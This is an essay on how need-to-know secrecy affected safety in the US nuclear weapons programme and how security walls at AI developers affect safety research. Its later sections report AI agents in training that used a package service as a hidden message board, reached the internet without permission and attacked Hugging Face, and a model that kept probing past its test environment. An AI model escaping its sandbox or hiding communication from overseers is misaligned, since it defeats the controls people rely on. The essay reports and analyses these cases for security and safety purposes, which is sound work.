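An individual assessment can cover the same pressures, such as close relatives abroad, debts and undeclared business interests, and employers can use it for citizens too. Whether it protects the company better depends on how well it identifies thieves.

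Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them foreign nationals, and one citizen and one foreign national intend to steal. Barring foreign nationals stops one thief and excludes 1,999 innocent people. Vetting that catches half of all thieves and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else also stops one thief on average, but excludes only about 100 innocent people. If vetting catches only one thief in ten, however, the bar stops five times as many thieves. These figures are invented, and nobody knows what share of thieves vetting really catches. The 2009 advisory board had doubts about reliability schemes, which is a reason not to assume that the share is high.

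Excluding 1,999 people would harm safety work much more than excluding 100. In either case, the company could reduce the harm by applying the rule only to people who can copy the weights or use unreleased models without safeguards. For most other staff, monitoring and limits on copying would improve security more than a background check.

According to a report in The Information cited by Homeland Security News Wire, officials had suggested barring foreign employees at US developers from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI. A week before the letter to Anthropic, a presidential memorandum instead directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting".

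This help could matter, because a private company cannot search the government's intelligence records. After the controls were lifted, Just Security called for a public framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of their work. Without one, a company has to guess which employees the government will accept. The October arrest gave the other side new support. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, said that foreign nationals at AI companies and weak federal oversight threatened national security.

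An employer could also use vetting to remove a researcher who complains about safety, and a government could use it to remove one of its critics. There is no documented case of this in the select agent programme or at an AI developer. An appeal to someone outside the company would make such misuse harder. If the appeal considered the circumstances, as the 2009 committee recommended for pathogen researchers, it would also let an honest researcher with an old conviction return to the laboratory.

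## Need-to-know and accidents in the US nuclear weapons complex

Compartmentalization limits what each person at a secret site learns. In the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, this secrecy kept workers who handled uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from learning that too much of it in one place could kill them.

### How the Manhattan Project divided information

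General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, which normally compartmentalized its secrets. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith 1961), an official account of the Los Alamos laboratory written just after the war, explains why the scientists there resisted compartmentalization. Many had seen it obstruct other war research. Designing a bomb also required physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers to solve unpredictable problems together, so nobody could say in advance who would need to know what.

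The Army agreed to let scientists talk freely inside Los Alamos but tightened the restrictions around it. The laboratory stood on a remote mesa in New Mexico, with one guarded fence around it and another around the town. Its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, ran its security policy, so no officer could stop the scientists from talking to one another. Staff with a scientific degree or equivalent training could attend a weekly talk on the laboratory's work. Regular attendees would have had a nearly complete picture of its progress, though speakers sometimes left out the figures. In return, staff accepted censorship of their mail and, until late 1944, could see friends outside only on laboratory business or in an emergency.

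The remote site suited both secrecy and work with explosives. The government's 1945 public account of the project, reproduced online as Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Work On The Atomic Bomb*, gives secrecy and safety as the two overriding considerations in choosing the site.

The Army set stricter limits on sharing information between sites. From June 1943, named representatives of Los Alamos could discuss the chemistry and metallurgy of bomb materials with the Chicago laboratory that was developing plutonium, but not the design of reactors or weapons, or when production quantities of the materials would arrive. Hawkins and colleagues record that Los Alamos learned "somewhat by accident" that uranium hydride, a possible bomb material, existed. The Los Alamos governing board complained that it could not plan the laboratory's research without delivery dates. Oppenheimer did not get permission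 to visit Oak Ridge until November 1943.

These restrictions mostly slowed work. But limiting what Los Alamos and Oak Ridge could tell each other was also dangerous, because the people who best understood chain reactions were at Los Alamos and most of the uranium was at Oak Ridge.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, from the much more common uranium-238. A uranium-235 nucleus split by a neutron releases between two and three neutrons on average, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction grows. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily than fast ones, so uranium dissolved in water can become critical with far less material than a lump of metal.

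In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his time there as a young physicist, Feynman tells how Los Alamos discovered that Oak Ridge did not know this. Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè asked to go there. The Army refused at first because it wanted to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and he asked if it wouldn't explode.

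According to Feynman, the Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb would need and concluded that there was no danger, because the plant would never hold that much purified material at once. It did not know that neutrons slowed by water can sustain a chain reaction in much less uranium. The workers could not correct the mistake because they did not know what the material was for.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated the safe quantities for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy fell ill with pneumonia, so Feynman carried the results to Oak Ridge. He found the danger worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons can pass through walls. The plant had fairly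 simple remedies: it could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart.

Before the meeting to explain this, a lieutenant told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed, a statement Oppenheimer had told him to use if the right people were missing from the meeting. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

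The engineers then formed small groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant. When Feynman came back some months later, they showed him plans in which no single stuck valve was supposed to let uranium accumulate. He couldn't read the blueprints, so he pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, hoping to learn whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes and realized he had found a flaw.

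### How well the story holds up

Feynman gave the talk about thirty years after the war to entertain an audience, and he is its hero. Hawkins and colleagues confirm the setting by describing the isolation of Los Alamos from the project's other sites as basic policy. The mission also appears in *Searching for a response* (2019), a paper by historians of physics about Feynman's wartime work on amplifiers, which says that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent nuclear disasters caused by "inexpert technicians". The paper cites earlier writing on Feynman, some of which may go back to his own stories, so this is only modest support. Its wording also places the blame on the technicians' lack of training, whereas at Oak Ridge the Army had decided to withhold the explanation.

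Feynman first said that water reduced the critical mass of uranium-235 to less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth. His first figure was right, and the second overstated the reduction. An early Los Alamos calculation put the critical mass of uranium-235 metal inside a shell of ordinary uranium at 15 kilograms, a figure that Hawkins and colleagues call correct within a reasonable error. Under the best conditions in water, about 0.8 kilograms is enough, roughly a nineteenth as much.

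He also exaggerated in saying that the plant would have blown up. Uranium in solution boils and pushes itself apart long before it can explode like a bomb, but it can give off a deadly burst of radiation first. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant and became critical, exposing eight workers to radiation, all of whom survived the immediate effects. The accident happened even though Oak Ridge had its own criticality specialists by then. Louis Slotin, one of the most experienced experimenters at Los Alamos, had died after a similar accident in 1946.

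How much people knew probably varied within Oak Ridge. The designers of the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated uranium isotopes by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers, seem to have recognised the risk early, and staff there set up a safety study in 1945. Young scientists also talked about the project among themselves, according to the summary at UNLV of an interview with the physicist Herbert York. But the chemist William Wilcox could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of prison, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview* (2006).

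Feynman's account also leaves open whether the workers who moved the containers ever learned the reason for the new rules. He names managers, engineers and Army officers at the meeting. If the explanation stopped with them, Oak Ridge had widened the group that understood the hazard without including the workers. That might have been enough, since an engineer who understands neutrons can lay out a storeroom so that labourers don't need to understand them. But Segrè understood neutrons and still missed the boxes behind the wall because he hadn't looked there, so someone with that knowledge also needed a reason to check the next room.

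The colonel had a reason for hesitating. Connecting the behaviour of slow neutrons to a huge plant in Tennessee would have revealed to a spy what the plant was for, even though physicists had published the basic facts about slow neutrons before the war. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, did work at Oak Ridge. He had a safety job checking radiation levels, which took him into many buildings.

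Openness at Los Alamos had also helped Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group there, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartmentalization would not have kept that design from him entirely, since he worked on it, but he would have learned less about the laboratory's other work.

Feynman gives another reason to tell people what they are working on. The young soldiers who ran the laboratory's calculating machines had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they solved nine in the next three months. They also found their own ways of correcting errors without starting again. Other changes may have contributed, since Feynman had replaced a manager who was neglecting the group, and they had begun running several problems at once. Still, people who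 know the purpose of a calculation or a dangerous process are better able to notice when something has gone wrong with it.

### One agency for weapons, safety and secrecy

The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the weapons sites in January 1947. It made the weapons, decided whether its own plants were safe, and controlled what anyone could publish about them. An official who withheld a report on contamination could therefore be protecting the country's secrets, the agency's reputation, or both.

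Secrecy had already limited safety at Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State. During the war its operator, Du Pont, proposed a practice evacuation, and Groves refused because he thought it would destroy the project's security. The *ACHRE Report*, written in the 1990s by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes another example from 1946, when a Hanford biologist posed as an agriculture department scientist to measure radioactive iodine in farm animals. Two security agents distracted the farmers while he held his instrument to the animals' throats. Hanford got the safety data it wanted, but the farmers did not learn that their animals might be contaminated.

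In 1954 Herbert Parker, who managed Hanford's radiation protection, warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Officials worried about the public's reaction, and also that contamination figures would let an enemy work out how much plutonium the site produced. The second worry was reasonable, because American intelligence was trying to work out Soviet plutonium production in the same way. But Hanford could have closed a stretch of river, or advised people to eat less fish, without publishing any measurements. It gave no public warning until many years later.

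### The Hanford release of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories by detecting the radioactive gases they gave off. In earlier trials from an aircraft, its instruments had picked up the gases as far as fifteen miles from Oak Ridge but no more than two miles from Hanford, because Hanford had become good at controlling its emissions. In October the Air Force, the Commission and General Electric, which by then ran Hanford, agreed that the plant would release more of the gases.

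Hanford made plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel and then dissolving it to separate the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released radioactive iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford normally let the fuel cool for 90 to 100 days first. For the experiment, later called the Green Run, it waited only 16 days, which left a quarter of the iodine, about 600 times as much as a 90-day wait would have. The operators also did not use the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90% of the iodine from the exhaust.

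Early on 3 December 1949, Hanford released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 through the chimney, almost certainly more than on any other day in its history. The planners had wanted weather that would carry the gas away and dilute it before it reached the ground, but it stayed near the site for several days. Staff measured radioactivity on plants at up to 400 times the permanent limit then in force to protect livestock.

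The release was deliberate, but nobody had intended contamination on that scale close to the plant. Parker judged the risk to staff negligible, but wrote that his department would resist another such release. Scientists did not yet know that the greatest danger was to children who drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Jack Healy, the Hanford scientist who gave the order to proceed, later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

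The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concluded that the Green Run had quite limited effects on public health. The experiment released about 1% as much iodine as Hanford's routine operations did between 1945 and 1947, so the neighbours had been exposed to far more iodine from those operations without being told.

The committee judged secrecy about the existence of a risk separately from secrecy about its purpose and the technical means. It found it hard to fault the government for hiding the purpose, since the Soviet Union could have changed its factories to avoid detection. But the government warned the public about many atomic bomb tests while keeping the bomb designs secret. A similar notice near Hanford would have let people stay indoors, though a foreign observer might have asked why a plant was planning to release gas. A warning about milk would have protected children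 better, but nobody knew enough to give one.

The Green Run's value to intelligence was also doubtful. The Air Force's classified histories do not mention it, and a 1952 Commission report on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine surveys instead. The government kept the experiment secret until 1986.

When people living downwind found out, many stopped believing official statements about radiation. The committee predicted that they would distrust even a well-conducted federal study of thyroid disease near Hanford. The study's final results, reported in 2002, showed no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, and some residents disputed them. The earlier secrecy had made it harder to reassure people about a risk that may have been small.

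### Two fires at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air, so workers handled the metal through gloves fixed into sealed boxes. On 11 September 1957 plutonium in one of these boxes ignited. The fire spread to the filters that kept plutonium out of the exhaust, and some plutonium escaped through the chimney, though estimates of the amount still differ widely. Local newspapers reported the fire, but the Commission told the public that the fire had not spread significant contamination.

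On 11 May 1969 plutonium scrap ignited in another building and started a much larger fire. Combustible shielding surrounded the boxes, and the engineers had been reluctant to install sprinklers because water can make plutonium critical, as it can uranium. Firefighters eventually used water in both fires, and the plutonium did not become critical. Most of what burned in 1969 stayed inside the building, and nobody died in either fire.

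After the 1969 fire, scientists in Colorado asked for tests of the soil outside the plant. The operator and the Commission declined, so Edward Martell, a chemist at a research centre in Boulder, and his colleagues took samples themselves and found plutonium. The Commission's scientists confirmed the finding and traced most of the plutonium to leaking drums of waste oil stored outdoors at the plant, and some to the 1957 fire. Residents therefore learned about contamination from the 1950s and 1960s only because outsiders were looking for the effects of the 1969 fire.

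There was a security case for hiding how much plutonium had burned, because the figure might have revealed how much the plant processed. The case for hiding soil contamination from leaking drums was much weaker, because outsiders could learn little from it about how many weapons a factory makes.

Need-to-know does not explain the second fire well. The plant's managers and safety staff knew about the first fire, which had similar fuel and ignition, but they had not made the buildings safe enough. Pressure to keep up production probably mattered more than missing information. The strongest argument that secrecy contributed is that if the public had known in 1957 that plutonium had escaped, it might have forced the Commission to spend more on fire protection, as the Commission did after 1969. This can't be confirmed.

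### Lawsuits and public opinion

In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer working for the Commission, told its Oak Ridge office to classify as secret any document on human experiments that might turn public opinion against the Commission or lead to lawsuits. Ordinary medical uses of radioactive materials were exempt. He did not claim that an enemy could learn anything from the documents.

The experiments included injections of plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947. Doctors wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so they could set safe limits for workers. Los Alamos had been pressing for this information since a plutonium accident in August 1944. Hawkins and colleagues record that its health staff complained at the time about slow progress at other sites. Much of the secrecy therefore covered research meant to improve safety. Surviving patients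 did not learn what had happened to them until the 1970s.

Haywood's instruction is useful because he gave his reasons, which officials rarely write down. By 1947 the government had already told the public that plutonium existed and that it had used the metal in a bomb. The only reasons the instruction gives for secrecy are lawsuits and bad publicity. By the definition used for laboratories and AI companies, this was concealment through security procedures, not a conflict between security and safety.

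The practice was institutional, not one officer's mistake. According to Goodman, who studied the radiation releases for the committee, the Commission's insurance branch had a formal role in deciding what to declassify, so that it could protect the agency and its officials from legal liability.

The Army's tests of radiological weapons, which were meant to make land uninhabitable by scattering radioactive material, show the same thing on a larger scale. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army released about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in 65 tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Joseph Hamilton, who chaired the panel reviewing the tests' safety, was an enthusiast for the weapons. He considered the health risk relatively slight but wanted to keep uranium prospectors away because their Geiger counters might reveal the tests. He then proposed announcing the tests, perhaps because he expected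 an announcement to attract less attention than a discovery, but officials refused.

A memorandum for President Truman warned that the public might react badly because it did not understand radiation. The Commission's own medical advisers disagreed and urged it to declassify the general subject, partly because scientists could then do better medical work on it. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that public reaction could be a legitimate security concern if a programme was vital to the country. This argument is dangerous because the people running a programme nearly always think it is vital. The Army's tests ended in 1953, when the military was cutting its budget and only the branch that ran them still strongly wanted the weapons.

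### What people inside the system achieved

Cleared staff improved safety a great deal without public pressure. Soon after the Commission took over, its advisers reviewed the plants and concluded that the country could no longer justify wartime levels of risk. Hanford's operators let fuel cool longer, chose better weather for releases, and installed scrubbers and filters. By 1949 the site's daily iodine emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. At Oak Ridge, scientists eventually measured more than 22,000 arrangements of material that could become critical, according to Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)*.

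In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to detonate, and a single switch was among the last things that stopped it. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, later developed a system of strong and weak links. A strong link is a switch that blocks the firing current unless it receives a complicated signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A weak link is a part that the firing circuit needs and that fails early in a fire, so that the weapon is disabled before the heat can damage the strong link.

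An outsider could not easily have designed this system, because it depends on exactly how a weapon fires, and those details would also have helped a thief trying to set off a stolen bomb. Engineers could find the flaw, test a repair and install it without publishing those details. But the repairs came slowly. Sandia had the new system in the 1970s, but some older weapons in service still lacked it around 1990, when Congress asked a small panel of cleared physicists to review weapon safety.

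Secrecy also seems to have protected some designs. American physicists worked out how to build a practical hydrogen bomb in 1951, but France, which also had capable physicists, did not test one until 1968. Other factors, including money and politics, also delayed France, so the gap is only suggestive. The most valuable secrets were about how to build weapons, and very few of them concerned the contamination of nearby farms.

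### The openness drive of the 1990s

In December 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced that the United States had carried out 204 nuclear tests it had never disclosed. She also released figures for plutonium production and promised to open the records of human experiments. A few weeks earlier, a New Mexico newspaper had identified several of the patients injected with plutonium. Also in December, Senator John Glenn published a GAO report on 13 deliberate releases of radioactivity. According to IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear war, the public had previously known about only one of these, the Green Run.

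President Clinton set up the committee on radiation experiments in January 1994. It spent a year and a half collecting hundreds of thousands of pages and holding public hearings, though agencies had lost or destroyed some of the records it wanted. According to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), the committee thought the radiation had probably done less harm than "the initial secrecy, however well motivated" and the government's later failures to be honest. This judgment covers harm to trust and to communities as well as to health, so cancer counts alone could not confirm it.

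Environmental law had changed since the Green Run in 1949, and agencies normally had to review a planned release and tell the public about it. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments warned that secrecy could undermine these procedures, and it was not sure that the law would prevent another such release. Congress had created the outside safety board in 1988 to address accidents at the weapons plants.

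The harm to security is harder to establish. Critics in Congress said that O'Leary was careless with secrets, and espionage scandals at the weapons laboratories later in the decade strengthened their case, although the suspected leaks mostly predated her tenure. There is no public evidence that another country used documents she released to improve its weapons, but intelligence agencies might well keep such evidence secret if they had it.

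The clearest security failure came from a different programme. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most records more than 25 years old, and in the rush some agencies opened files that still contained information about weapons. In 1998 Congress required reviewers to check such records page by page unless they were highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets. The rule reduced the chance of releasing a weapon design by mistake, but it also slowed the release of the other records in the same boxes.

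## Walls between colleagues at AI developers

AI developers also restrict what their own staff can access and share. Some rules limit who can open or copy a model's weights, and these matter most to safety researchers who study a model's internals. Other rules limit what colleagues may tell each other about a project, which is closer to the secrecy that kept Oak Ridge's workers from learning that uranium solution could kill them.

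### How developers guard the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls that came with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the model's weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at that moment. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who steals one employee's password would still have to deceive a colleague.

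Anthropic's laptops run only approved programs, which blocks simpler malicious software. Changes to the code that protects the weights need extra review. The company also caps how fast data can leave, and it thinks it may eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

Elsewhere, developers sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own machines, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected this to become rarer.

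Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out RAND's five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
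| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The best state hacking agencies when the target is a top priority |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading developers at roughly level 3. Anthropic's own standard, AI Safety Level 3, has a similar name but is weaker against insiders. It is meant to stop employees who have no access to the systems that process the weights, but not those who have access or can request it temporarily.

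The standard therefore does not claim to stop anyone who studies a model's internals by working directly on those systems. A security team can respond by watching these researchers more closely or by having fewer of them. Having fewer is simpler, but the company could lose safety research.

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches that level, or seems likely to, needs extra safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking, and it applied its strictest controls to all work with that model.

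The next level of security would change researchers' working lives much more. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes an air-gapped network containing "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that hold the weights and run only a minimum of approved software. Hardware would limit how much data could cross an enclave's boundary, so that even a thief who defeated every other control could not get the weights out. Staff would work in rooms built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence.

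### What a cap on outgoing data stops

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, so the weights take up one terabyte. If data can leave the protected network at no more than 100 kilobytes per second in total, copying the weights out takes about 116 days. A thief could halve that by storing each number less precisely, but would still have to go unnoticed for nearly two months.

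An interpretability researcher tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activations. At the earlier example's rate of two megabytes per word, recording the activations for one million tokens (words or parts of words), the length of several long novels, produces two terabytes of data, twice the size of the model.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 100 kilobytes per second |
|---|---|---|
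| The weights | 1 terabyte | 116 days |
| Activations for one million tokens, all 100 layers | 2 terabytes | 231 days |
| Activations for one million tokens, one layer | 20 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| The text of those million tokens | About 4 megabytes | 40 seconds |
| One score per token from a detector run inside | 2 megabytes | 20 seconds |

The cap therefore blocks a researcher who needs the full recording outside, just as it blocks a thief. An exception for research would be dangerous because weights and activations are both long lists of numbers, and permission to move two terabytes of activations would let a thief take out two copies of the weights. A reviewer could not easily tell them apart by looking, especially if the thief had encrypted the file.

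Running the analysis inside the network avoids most of the problem. A researcher can record activations there, train a small detector on them and take out only the results. OpenAI already does something like this on a large scale. Its monitoring begins with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

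Limits on software are then likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cap. Interpretability researchers constantly write new programs, many of which fail. If a security team takes a day to approve each program for use inside an enclave, a researcher who needs five attempts spends a working week on work that would otherwise take an afternoon. This is an inference from the proposed standard's rules, since no developer is known to operate under them yet.

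The cap also has to apply to all employees combined. If each of 1,000 employees had a separate allowance of 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who controlled all their accounts could take the weights in under three hours. If they shared one allowance of that size, each would get less than nine megabytes a day, about as much as a few photographs. Anthropic has not published its rate, but in 2025 it described its caps as preliminary and expected to lower them until someone would probably detect a theft before the thief could finish it.

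### Information tenting

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) is about the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A cap on data doesn't protect them, because someone can pass on a few in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. They could help a hostile government, so a developer has a security reason to limit who knows them.

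OpenAI has restricted what colleagues can know about each other's work through a practice it calls "information tenting", in which only people the company has admitted to a project's tent may know about the project. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had used this for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and that the tent separated code, data and even conversations between teams. OpenAI also limited the spaces where staff could discuss sensitive work, according to Wilkins's Futurism article *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, which is based on Financial Times reporting.

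The same measures included fingerprint scanners and a "deny-by-default" rule, which blocks the company's computers from connecting to the internet unless someone approves the connection. This rule doesn't stop colleagues from talking to each other.

OpenAI had reasons to worry about theft. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and took information about its technology. An intruder can reach more when every employee has access to everything. OpenAI also accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of copying its models, although DeepSeek would have done that by collecting the models' answers, which tents do little to prevent. Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers at the time, so some of the secrecy may have been commercial.

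Tents could make an accident more likely in two ways. A safety researcher outside the tent might learn about a new kind of model too late to design tests for it. An engineer who had seen a similar model misbehave might never hear that colleagues were about to repeat the mistake. Neither is known to have happened at OpenAI. The company published safety tests of o1 when it released the first version in September 2024, so at least some safety staff were inside that tent. It isn't publicly known how many there were or how early they joined.

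### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, and The Information reported that the company accused them of leaking. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team responsible for controlling future, more capable AI. He gave his side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June.

Aschenbrenner said that he had sent three outside researchers a document he had written about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, to get their comments. He said that he had first removed a reference to a planned computing cluster, and that sharing safety ideas in this way was normal at the company. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028.

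He also said that OpenAI had earlier formally warned him for sending board members a memo criticising its security, and that managers told him the memo was why they dismissed him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for deciding centrally what employees may share outside the company. An employee may not know which details would help a spy who already has other information, and a spy could pose as a friendly reviewer. But if Aschenbrenner's description is accurate, the line the company cited revealed its expectations, not how to build or steal a model. Keeping it secret would then have done little for security, while the outside comments might have improved the company's safety plans. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the document.

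The case also concerned a document that went outside the company, so it is only indirect evidence about walls between colleagues. It may have led other staff to show their drafts to fewer people. In essays published that June, Aschenbrenner himself argued that AI developers needed far stricter security, including air-gapped computing centres and a rigid division of information among staff.

### The pauses of summer 2026

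In response to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. In a statement first published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

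For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August it said many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while staff moved them to more secure environments. Staff were to move safety and alignment work first.

This is the best-documented case of security controls interrupting research inside an AI developer, and some of the interrupted work must have concerned safety. However, OpenAI imposed the controls because its own models had escaped, so the main purpose was to prevent another accident. It also moved some staff to security, safety and alignment. Safety research as a whole could have benefited even if particular experiments stopped for weeks.

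The treatment of the model that drove the attack is harder to judge. OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and later described its weights as quarantined. Fortune (2026) inferred that the company might have slowed or stopped research in that area. A quarantine keeps a dangerous model away from thieves and from anyone who might run it carelessly, but it also makes the best example of a serious failure harder to study.

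"Restricted" may mean that a few people can still run the model with permission. OpenAI also had a great deal of other evidence, including the agents' messages and reasoning, which it used to work out why they behaved as they did. But someone would have to run the model again to answer some questions, such as whether the agents would have stopped if they had been told that a task was impossible. The outside investigators wanted that to be possible.

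### Warnings that did not reach the right people

In May 2026, two months before the attack, agents in training began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using this message board late that month and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

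OpenAI blames this accident on weaknesses in how it escalated warnings, and there is no evidence that a security rule kept the teams apart. It still looks like the kind of accident that compartmentalization would cause, because one team held information that another needed.

A detail in OpenAI's technical report also counts against secrecy as the explanation. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responding staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. So some of the people responding to security alerts knew the crucial fact eight days before the July incident. They seem to have misjudged it or failed to pass it on.

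OpenAI responded by bringing the specialists closer together. The most serious alerts now go to its safety, security and research teams at the same time, and those teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New rules also cover who must respond and who may approve restarting a test. A developer with strict tents would find this harder, because the people who receive an alert need to know enough about the project to understand the alert.

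### What safety researchers have reported

Current and former staff have spoken more about publishing and computing power than about which models they could use. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead the OpenAI team Aschenbrenner worked on, resigned and wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get enough computing power for its research. This is a first-hand account of a company limiting safety work, but the limit was unrelated to preventing theft.

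*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with people at the companies, collects accounts of how freely AI developers publish research, which differ even within one company. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had published most of its work relevant to existential risk, while Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. Google DeepMind reportedly held back some strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. A senior researcher at Anthropic described colleagues as "generally very free to publish things".

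Withholding research can work against safety because another developer may release a model that the research could have made safer. Security is sometimes a good reason to withhold it, for instance when a paper explains how to get round a released model's safeguards. But according to the essay, most work probably goes unpublished for lack of time, and companies may also want to protect their reputations or keep an advantage, none of which reduces the risk of theft.

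None of these accounts describes safety researchers losing access to a model inside their own company, though employees might not feel free to describe it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. The controls on weights, the tents and the pauses are documented, but the claim that walls between colleagues have hidden a danger at an AI developer is an inference from how such walls work, supported by what happened at Oak Ridge.

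The recent proposal *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger protection for internal models that are riskier than anything the company sells. These include models without safeguards and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or cheat to study the behaviour. Safety researchers use both constantly, so if a developer adopted the recommendation carelessly, its strictest security rules would apply to its safety staff, while the people building ordinary products would work as before.

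The essay proposes limiting this by assessing each model's risk individually. A small model trained to cheat at a game may be harmless if stolen, but the theft of a version of the company's best model that will help with weapons would be a disaster. The essay also proposes that companies survey staff about how stricter security would affect their work, which would provide the missing evidence.

### Secure tools and models that try to leave

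Most safety researchers don't need a copy of the weights. They can question a model through an internal service, which could also let them record activations, change them and observe the effects. The developer can log each request and limit how much data comes back. Researchers keep nearly all the scientific value, and someone who steals a password gets access to the service instead of the weights. How well this works depends on how many kinds of experiment the service supports. Researchers tend to discover new problems with methods that nobody has built a tool for, so some of them will still need direct access to the weights.

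Security controls also help against a model that tries to steal its own weights, since a cap on outgoing data slows the model as it would a human spy. This danger is becoming less hypothetical. OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop when they met the limits of their test environment, while a newer one often kept looking for ways to act outside it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that models can find a way out, though they are not reported to have copied their own weights.

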